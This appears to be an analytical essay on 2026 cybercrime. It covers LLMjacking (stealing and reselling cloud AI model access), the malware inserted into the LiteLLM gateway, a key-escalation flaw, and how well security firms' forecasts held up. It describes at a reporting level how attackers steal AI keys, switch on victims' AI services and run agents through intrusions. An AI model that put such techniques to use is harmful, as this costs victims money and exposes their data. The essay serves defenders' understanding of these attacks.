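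Stolen credentials may give an intruder access to more than AI models. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* describes an intruder who found a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed and used it to enter a company's Google Cloud account. The intruder switched on Google's AI services, searched the company's database for more keys, and ran an AI system on the company's data. The intruder also requested a larger allowance of graphics processors, again at the company's expense.

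### Sysdig's 2024 report

Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes how attackers used an old flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, to break into a system and steal cloud credentials. They then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's cloud account. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services without running a real query, and it also looked up whether the account was recording prompts.

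The script mentioned OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that forwards requests from many people using a shared pool of keys, without showing them the keys. Brucato reasonably inferred that the attackers meant to sell access, but Sysdig did not report seeing a sale.

Brucato also calculated what such an attack could cost. Claude 2 was priced at $0.008 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.024 per 1,000 written, an average of $0.016. The cloud provider let an account process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and Brucato assumed the attacker used four regions.

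- One minute in one region costs 500 × $0.016 = $8.
- One day in one region costs $8 × 1,440 minutes = $11,520.
- One day in four regions costs $11,520 × 4 = $46,080.

This is a hypothetical worst case that assumes the attacker uses the full allowance all day, with equal numbers of input and output tokens. Agents usually use far more input than output. If 90% of the tokens were input, the average price would fall to $0.0096 per 1,000 and the daily cost to about $27,600.

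### Million-dollar bills and LLM mixers

By 2026, some actual bills exceeded Brucato's worst case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published with Mandiant on 2 November, covers attacks on financial, retail, technology and transport companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, some incidents led to charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations' charges reached $1 million before they cut off the attackers. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, but Google's figure is for a day.

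Unit 42, a competitor of Mandiant, also handled cases in which charges came close to a million dollars and attackers had connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes. Both firms reported losses of this size, which makes the figure more credible, but both sell help against such attacks and neither has said how common losses that large are.

A company can be a victim of LLMjacking even if it doesn't use AI. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that, in several incidents, the victim's AI services were off until the attackers turned them on.

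The thieves and the sellers are often different people, much like the access brokers and extortionists in an ordinary intrusion. Google calls services that collect and resell stolen access "LLM mixers". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) lists their prices at $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, presumably depending on the model. One mixer, Jet Night, sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250.

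Google believes Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. Its low price alone doesn't prove this, because a seller can also save money by secretly sending customers' requests to a cheaper model. Unit 42 warns buyers about this risk. But Google also linked the service to one thief, who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left a victim with nearly $1 million in costs.

Those numbers imply just under $2 a call. At $5 per million tokens, a $2 call would need about 400,000 tokens, the length of several novels. Coding agents send long records with each request, but 400,000 tokens would be a very high average. The million may cover more than those eight hours. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* attributes it to the service without giving a time period.

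The victim's loss is also a poor guide to the criminals' income. Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in a million dollars. Some attackers may not care about income. According to Business Standard's *LLMJacking*, CrowdStrike uses the term "cost harvesting" for deliberately running up a bill to hurt the victim. From the bill alone, this would look much like resale.

### What a model gateway does

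A company that uses several providers' models has to deal with several sets of keys, bills and request formats. A model gateway is a program that takes requests from the company's software in one format, forwards each to the right provider, adds up the cost and keeps a log. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, it connects to more than 100 AI services and has had over 480 million downloads.

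The gateway needs the providers' real keys to forward requests. It can give the machine-tool maker's programmer a separate key that works only on the gateway and has a spending limit. Unit 42, whose parent company sells a gateway, recommends gateways as a defence against LLMjacking because they keep the real keys off programmers' computers. But an intruder who takes over the gateway may get every provider's key at once.

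### TeamPCP's attack on LiteLLM

In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP put malware into LiteLLM by first tampering with Trivy, a free security tool that developers use to scan software for known flaws. The group released a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy as a safety check and always fetched the latest version, so it ran the malicious one, which stole the system's credentials.

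On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers bypassed the project's normal release process and that its source code on GitHub was never affected. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and environment variables. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

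PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. The attackers had made a mistake that caused the malware to keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* says that these crashes led to the discovery.

The attack reached people who installed LiteLLM in that period without specifying a version. Some may not have known they were installing it, since AI agent frameworks and other programs fetch LiteLLM automatically. Users of the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were safe because the image used fixed versions of its components. This practice, known as pinning, worked well here but would have protected only some users of postmark-mcp.

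LiteLLM has not said how many people installed the malicious versions. The package's download total doesn't show this, because it covers the package's whole history. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP made money from stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion groups, and that Mandiant responded to numerous incidents. Those incidents came from the whole campaign, which also affected Trivy and the security firm Checkmarx, so LiteLLM's share is unknown.

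Google warned that the LiteLLM attack could expose many AI keys. The attackers could have sold those keys to a mixer, but nobody has publicly traced a key stolen in the attack to one. The compromise was a supply-chain attack on AI software, though its known profits came from ordinary extortion.

### The flaw in LiteLLM's keys

The genuine software had a separate flaw, CVE-2026-40217. Help Net Security reports that an attacker exploited the flaw in a company's LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. An administrator can normally create new keys and raise spending limits, so the limit on the programmer's key would no longer protect the company.

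TeamPCP needed victims to install a malicious version, whereas an attacker using this flaw needs an ordinary key and a vulnerable gateway they can reach. The number of gateways open to the internet therefore matters.

### What 23,000 exposed gateways means

TrendAI, part of Trend Micro, found more than 23,000 LiteLLM instances exposed to the internet, over 3,000 of them with MCP enabled, according to IT-Online. An MCP-enabled gateway can also connect models to tools and data, so an intruder might use it to reach a company's files or databases, depending on which tools it offers.

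"Exposed" means a stranger's computer can reach the gateway. An exposed gateway may still require a key, not have the flaw, or hold no keys worth stealing. A company may expose its gateway deliberately so staff can use it from home. Some of the 23,000 are probably experiments, and others may be decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers.

Attackers look for such systems. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys run by the firm Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* found that one resale service typically tested an exposed system two to eight hours after a public scan, so an owner has little time to correct a mistake. But the sessions count attempts, and decoys are there to attract them, so these figures don't show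 how many of TrendAI's 23,000 gateways anyone has broken into.

### Will it overtake cryptomining?

Criminals have long used stolen cloud accounts for cryptomining, running calculations on the victims' servers to earn cryptocurrency for themselves. TrendAI forecasts that abuse of AI models will overtake cryptomining as the most common way to profit from a compromised cloud account. Google also expects criminals to favour LLMjacking.

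The trend supports the forecasts. Jamie Collier of Google Threat Intelligence Group said that his team saw only a few incidents at the start of 2026 but now sees a real ecosystem, and Infor.pl reports that average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled during the year. Demand may also be changing. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig said that users of stolen models have gone from doing college homework to building attack tools. Sysdig had seen such a tool run on a model whose owner had left it open to the internet, though only in testing.

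None of this shows how LLMjacking compares with cryptomining. CrowdStrike found that criminal activity aimed at cloud systems rose 171% in the year to June 2026, but that figure combines credential theft, cryptomining and AI abuse. Access to AI models made up 16% of the MITRE ATLAS techniques it recorded, but ATLAS covers only attacks involving AI, so that figure can't be compared with cryptomining either. In ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, Allan Juma of ESET still calls LLMjacking niche and says there is little data on it in South Africa.

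Incident responders are also likely to overestimate LLMjacking's share, because a company that receives a $100,000 bill overnight calls for help, while a cryptominer that slightly raises server load may go unnoticed for months. Morin points out that small-scale theft of AI access can also go unnoticed, but LLMjacking became famous through its more conspicuous cases.

Cryptomining also suits criminals because it needs no customers and works on almost any server. A mixer needs a steady supply of new keys, and Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the theft and cancelled their keys. Spending limits would make each stolen key worth much less. Unit 42 warns that an attacker with a privileged account can remove limits and switch off alerts, but limits would stop a thief who has only an ordinary key.

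LLMjacking may already cost its worst-hit victims more per day than cryptomining does, but TrendAI's forecast is about which method is most common, measured by the number of accounts. The forecast is plausible for 2027. Checking it would require a count of compromised cloud accounts by what the intruder used them for, and neither TrendAI nor Google has published a baseline figure for 2026.

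## How the forecasts have held up

Many other forecasts from security firms are as hard to check as TrendAI's about cryptomining, but three large firms reviewed their predictions for 2026.

### How the firms graded themselves

In Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity in 2026* (2026), Haider Pasha, one of the company's security chiefs, reviewed how six of its predictions had held up by the middle of the year and called none of them wrong. He gave a figure for only one. The ratio of machine and software accounts, including those of AI agents, to people's accounts had grown from 82:1 to 109:1.

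Pasha thought the data poisoning prediction was the furthest from reality. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data an AI system relies on. He wrote that the problem was worse than predicted but named no attack and gave no count, so readers can't tell whether poisoning had increased or customers had only become more worried about it.

Fortinet's *Cyberthreat Predictions for 2026* (2025) reviewed the firm's forecasts for 2025 and found that many had come true faster than expected. One was that criminals would move from experimenting with AI to using it fully in their operations. As evidence, Fortinet cited their routine use of AI for social engineering, collecting passwords and writing scripts. Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw no paradigm shift. Both firms could be right, because using a chatbot to write phishing emails is operational use but not a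 paradigm shift. That also means Fortinet's prediction was easy to satisfy.

In April, Fortinet (2026) announced that the most capable criminal groups now worked as semi-autonomous enterprises, as it had predicted for 2026. But the announcement relied on data from 2025, so Fortinet had probably predicted something it was already seeing.

The company's next review, in the 2027 report it published on 24 November (Fortinet, 2026), was more careful to separate what researchers have demonstrated from what criminals do. Manky says events supported the main prediction, that more automation and specialisation would make criminals more efficient. He also says that progress on individual tasks does not yet show that a fully autonomous attack can work reliably in an unfamiliar environment. A year earlier, Fortinet had called autonomous criminal agents the defining change of 2026.

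Of the three firms, only TrendAI is known to have admitted that some of its forecasts were wrong. According to Heute's *Falsches Update könnte riesigen IT-Ausfall auslösen* (2026), TrendAI judged four of its 12 forecasts for 2026 fully right, six partly right and two wrong. Counting each partly right forecast as half gives a score of 7 out of 12, or 58%.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the AI field that publicly grades its own predictions, has almost the same score. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. But it graded a third of its forecasts as wrong, while TrendAI graded a sixth of its own as wrong and put half in the middle category, where a lenient grader has more leeway.

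Some scales have no grade for a failed forecast. Fidelis Security (2026) graded its six forecasts "confirmed", "accelerating" or "emerging", so a forecast that had failed completely would have had to count as "emerging".

### Predictions that could have failed

Trend Micro, TrendAI's parent company, predicted that ransomware attacks would become "increasingly automated and adaptive" from start to finish. This would be true if even one gang automated one more step. Fortinet's prediction that botnets (networks of hijacked computers) would remain the backbone of cybercrime was nearly as hard to get wrong.

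A prediction is easier to assess if it rules something out. Trend Micro said that state-backed hackers would use more AI but that people would still control their objectives and strategy. On the public evidence, this has held. Vapor Panda's operators, for example, stepped in at decision points. Trend Micro also said that AI would automate the discovery of zero-days and the writing of exploits, while exploitation itself would remain "attacker-driven". If that means a person has to launch each attack, exploit_agent is a counterexample.

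Fortinet described a ransomware affiliate (a criminal who carries out attacks with a gang's software) launching ten attacks in the time one used to take. This was close to a measurable prediction, but Fortinet gave it as an illustration and did not say how long one attack used to take.

Trend Micro also rated the likelihood of ten threats for 2026. It rated eight "high", autonomous AI agents as attack vectors "medium", and AI supply-chain attacks "low". The supply-chain category covered compromised models and MCP connections. In 2026, however, researchers found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, and TeamPCP put malware into LiteLLM. These cases may not strictly fit the category, since a skill is not an MCP server and LiteLLM is not a model. But TrendAI's own review lists compromised agents and new openings through AI gateways and MCP servers among the developments it observed.

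If reviewers check only whether a threat appeared, a firm gets as much credit for a threat it called unlikely as for one it called likely. The Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting, avoids this problem. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

If "high" means 80% and "low" means 20%, the Brier score for a threat that appears is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it was rated "high" and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it was rated "low". Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who said 50% every time would get 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but an average over many predictions would be much stronger evidence. A firm that uses words like "high" can calculate that average only after defining them as probabilities.

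Trend Micro's publicity was bolder than its forecast. When it released the predictions, Trend Micro (2025) said AI and automation were already letting criminals run entire campaigns autonomously, from reconnaissance to extortion. Almost a year later, Robert McArdle, TrendAI's director of cybercrime research, told a conference in Dublin that ransomware had been "pretty stagnant and boring" for a couple of years. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (2026) reports his view that gangs had mostly used AI to work faster, and that the overall process, from buying access to threatening to publish stolen data, had not changed. Gangs used AI to pick out the most valuable data, and some had chatbots handle the first stage of negotiations.

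### New attacks or faster ones

Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, published on 2 January 2026, flatly predicted that attackers would not use AI to create new attack vectors that year. Tenable, which sells software for finding weaknesses in a company's systems, instead expected attacks to become cheaper and more numerous. Its product chief, Eric Doerr, allowed that AI "might even find a new zero day or two".

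The larger campaigns of 2026 mostly fit this prediction. The PaperCut attacker used published flaws, Storm-0940 used stolen credentials, and Vapor Panda read Greek officials' mail with old keys. The two-factor bypass that Google found in May could be one of Doerr's zero-days, if AI found the flaw.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, reached much the same view in November. According to Khaama Press, he said attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, but not necessarily using entirely new methods. Fortinet's figures also suggest that attackers are moving faster. The company put the time they took to exploit a flaw in critical outbreaks at 24 to 48 hours, down from 4.76 days in earlier reports, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of flaw.

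The forecasts of autonomous attacks contradict Tenable less than their headlines suggest. Fortinet also wrote that no single new technique would define 2026 and that criminals would care more about throughput. The two firms disagreed mainly about how much of the work people would still do. Events in 2026 moved towards Fortinet's view, since agents carried out long stretches of real intrusions, although a person usually still chose the targets.

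Faster and larger attacks can still hurt a company that has seen every method before. A school that installed PaperCut's emergency patch within four days was safe from the campaign that began on 31 August, while one that patched monthly may not have been. Tenable's advice to concentrate on basic maintenance therefore holds up well, but companies have less time to do it.

Tenable's prediction does not cover attacks on the victim's own AI. In the Cline incident, for example, the developers' use of a model gave the attacker a way in. Such an attack had no close equivalent before companies used agents, but it does not contradict Tenable's prediction, read literally, because the attacker did not use AI to create the opening.

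Kara Sprague, chief executive of the security company HackerOne, says in IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* that the industry underestimated how hard agents would be to secure. Trend Micro's lower ratings for threats to companies' AI support her view.

### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from a research group at MIT's business school, reported that AI drove 80% of the ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a security vendor.

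The researchers had records of 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups they called AI-enabled. A table lists eight such groups, whose attacks add up to 2,272, so the researchers counted every attack by a group if they believed the group used AI at all. Under this method, a single use of AI by a member of LockBit would be enough to classify all 815 of the group's attacks as AI-driven.

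The evidence that the groups used AI was also poor. The table below gives the source that the paper's footnote cites for each group.

| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | web page saying the group was "poised" to use AI in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA advisory |
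| Cactus | 93 | Darktrace article on stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | web page about one victim |
| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point report on the group |

Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of the CISA advisories cited in the report mentions AI. The report cites these advisories for four groups, which account for 1,707 attacks, three-quarters of the total it attributes to AI. Its source for Akira is a forecast about 2025, which can't show what the group did in the previous two years.

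The evidence of AI use is strongest for FunkSec, because several researchers believe a language model partly wrote its ransomware. Counting only FunkSec's 74 attacks would have given a share of 2.6%, and even that would assume AI mattered in all of them.

The paper also described the 2017 outbreaks WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, although both spread by ordinary code. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, mocked the paper's methods. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, specialists could not see how the researchers had decided that an attack involved AI.

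The figure circulated for about half a year before critics challenged it. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) reported that the group had determined that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic was not theoretical and that criminals were deploying autonomous agents. By then, the claim had changed from the share of attacks by groups that may have used AI to the share that AI carried out. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the criticism in late October and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

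The researcher Kevin Beaumont, the paper's most prominent critic, based his objection on incident response. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that serious responders all report the same entry points, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. He added that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His criticism of the paper still stands, but later cases have weakened that claim. In 2026 Unit 42 handled an extortion case in which one person used agents throughout, and Sophos confirmed that an operator who developed malware with agents had deployed ransomware.

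Other figures linking AI to ransomware raise the same questions. Fortinet counted 7,831 ransomware victims in its 2026 report, up 389% from about 1,600 a year earlier, and said that criminal kits such as WormGPT and FraudGPT had contributed to the rise. Its announcement does not explain how the company established this. Part of the rise may come from a narrow earlier count, since Fidelis Security cites 2,302 victims on criminals' leak sites in the first quarter of 2025 alone, more than Fortinet's earlier figure for a whole year. Manky himself now warns that what criminals advertise does not always become a reliable service.

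### Firms that sell the defence

Security firms sell protection against the attacks they forecast. In the review, Pasha mentions Idira, the identity platform that Palo Alto Networks built after buying CyberArk, and recommends secure browsers, which the company also sells. Hultquist concluded that defenders would have to "embrace agentic defense", and Google introduced AI Threat Defense alongside his team's report. The product combines Gemini with software from Wiz, automatic repair of flaws and Mandiant's intelligence.

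Commercial interest doesn't always make a forecast more alarming. Tenable's prediction was the least dramatic, but it supports sales of Tenable's products just as directly, because a company that believes in basic maintenance will pay for help finding unpatched machines. Unit 42's finding that existing products catch most AI-related malware also helps sell its firm's products. So a reader can't correct for the bias by assuming that every threat is smaller than the firm says.

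Statements against a firm's own interest are more useful. TrendAI's two admitted misses are one example. Another is from Corey Thuen, who runs the security company Gravwell and told IT Brew that forecasts of supercharged attacks and social engineering had come true, but that much of the talk of AI "going rogue" was marketing hype. He goes too far if he counts the Hugging Face breach as hype, because CrowdStrike helped verify OpenAI's account of it.

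The firms' best reply is that they have evidence nobody else can collect. An academic could not have found the transcripts of Vapor Panda's instructions or counted sign-ins at ConnectWise's customers. IT-Online reports that by May 2026 Kaspersky had counted more than 92,000 attacks in which malware or unwanted software posed as a popular AI product, most often Claude, Cursor or ChatGPT. Kaspersky could count them only because its products run on customers' machines.

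This is a good reason to read the reports, but it doesn't make their forecasts reliable. TrendAI's *Cyber Risk Report* (2026) warns that its figures describe the firm's customers and are not a statistically representative sample. By contrast, anyone could check the MIT-linked paper's footnotes, and critics did. If its 80% figure had rested on a vendor's private telemetry, it might still be in use.

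### Bodies that sell nothing

Government agencies do not sell security products, although they do have an interest in protecting their budgets. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre assessed how AI would change the cyber threat up to 2027. It judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more efficient, but that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. British government analysts use "unlikely" for a probability of roughly 25 to 35 per cent.

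The forecast has held so far, and Google's staged timeline also places sophisticated autonomous attacks in 2027. The Hugging Face breach comes closest to an exception.

Agencies still rely on security firms for much of their information. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, compiles its annual threat report largely from published incidents and other organisations' findings. The 2025 edition repeated an outside estimate that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of social engineering.

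Agencies' investigations can add evidence, as when the FBI's alert on ARTEX reported which models dominated on attackers' installations. TrendAI now cites one ARTEX case, reported by the FBI, as proof that criminals already delegate entire intrusions to AI. But that case is probably the Storm-0940 campaign, in which a state-aligned group's attempts mostly failed.

### Forecasts for 2027 that can be checked

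Vladislav Tushkanov, who heads Kaspersky's AI research centre, told IT-Online that exact predictions even a year ahead have become nearly impossible. Some forecasters have still predicted events specific enough to check. Professional Security's *AI, cyber predictions* lists several from the research firm Forrester, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes the theft of a closed model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

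| Forecaster | Forecast for 2027 | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZeroFox | an AI-run campaign against dozens of organisations | the attacker's logs, showing who made the decisions |
| TrendAI | criminal markets price compromised systems by their AI access | prices of similar systems with and without AI accounts |
| TrendAI | a faulty security patch causes a large-scale outage | the software maker's account of the cause |
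| Kaspersky | providers' controls have little effect on attackers | what attackers do after a provider bans them |
| Forrester | an AI-generated software flaw causes a global outage | the cause, plus records of who or what wrote the code |
| State of AI Report | an AI-led attack steals a closed model's complete weights | the developer's confirmation, or a matching copy |

ZeroFox's forecast may already have come true, depending on whether a campaign that needed one approval counts as "AI-run". The PaperCut campaign reached hundreds of organisations in 2026, but its system paused once for approval. If a single approval disqualifies a campaign, investigators would need records of every instruction to tell whether it qualified.

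TrendAI's forecast about criminal prices runs to the end of 2027, according to IT-Online. Criminals already sell AI accounts separately, and Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* reports that thieves took settings files for MCP and coding assistants in 2026. Neither fact shows that AI access raises the price of a whole compromised system. To test this, a researcher would have to compare listings for companies of similar size in the same country, some with AI accounts and some without. ZeroFox's price records could support such a comparison, though less well if sales keep moving to private channels.

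McArdle expects frameworks like ARTEX to reduce the value of network access, because attackers will be able to break in themselves. But ZeroFox's average price for lower-tier access had already fallen by roughly two-thirds since early 2023, before ARTEX appeared in July 2026. A further fall in 2027 would therefore only weakly support McArdle's forecast unless it was much steeper than the earlier one.

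Kaspersky argues that open models can already do offensive work, that people can strip out their safeguards, and that ordinary hardware is often enough to run them. Attackers' use of DeepSeek models with ARTEX supports this, and Vapor Panda may also have run models on its own machines. But criminals also pay for stolen access to commercial models, which would make little sense if free ones were just as good. If Kaspersky is right, the trade in access to Claude and GPT models should shrink in 2027, at least among attackers. Providers could test this more directly by publishing how often banned groups reappeared with an open model and whether their attacks became more or less effective.

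The two outage forecasts are easy to confirm but hard to interpret. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and AI-driven deadlines played no part. Another such outage in 2027 would satisfy TrendAI's wording. TrendAI reasons that AI finds flaws so quickly that software makers test their fixes too little. Supporting that reasoning would require the maker of the faulty patch to disclose how long it tested the patch and why it hurried.
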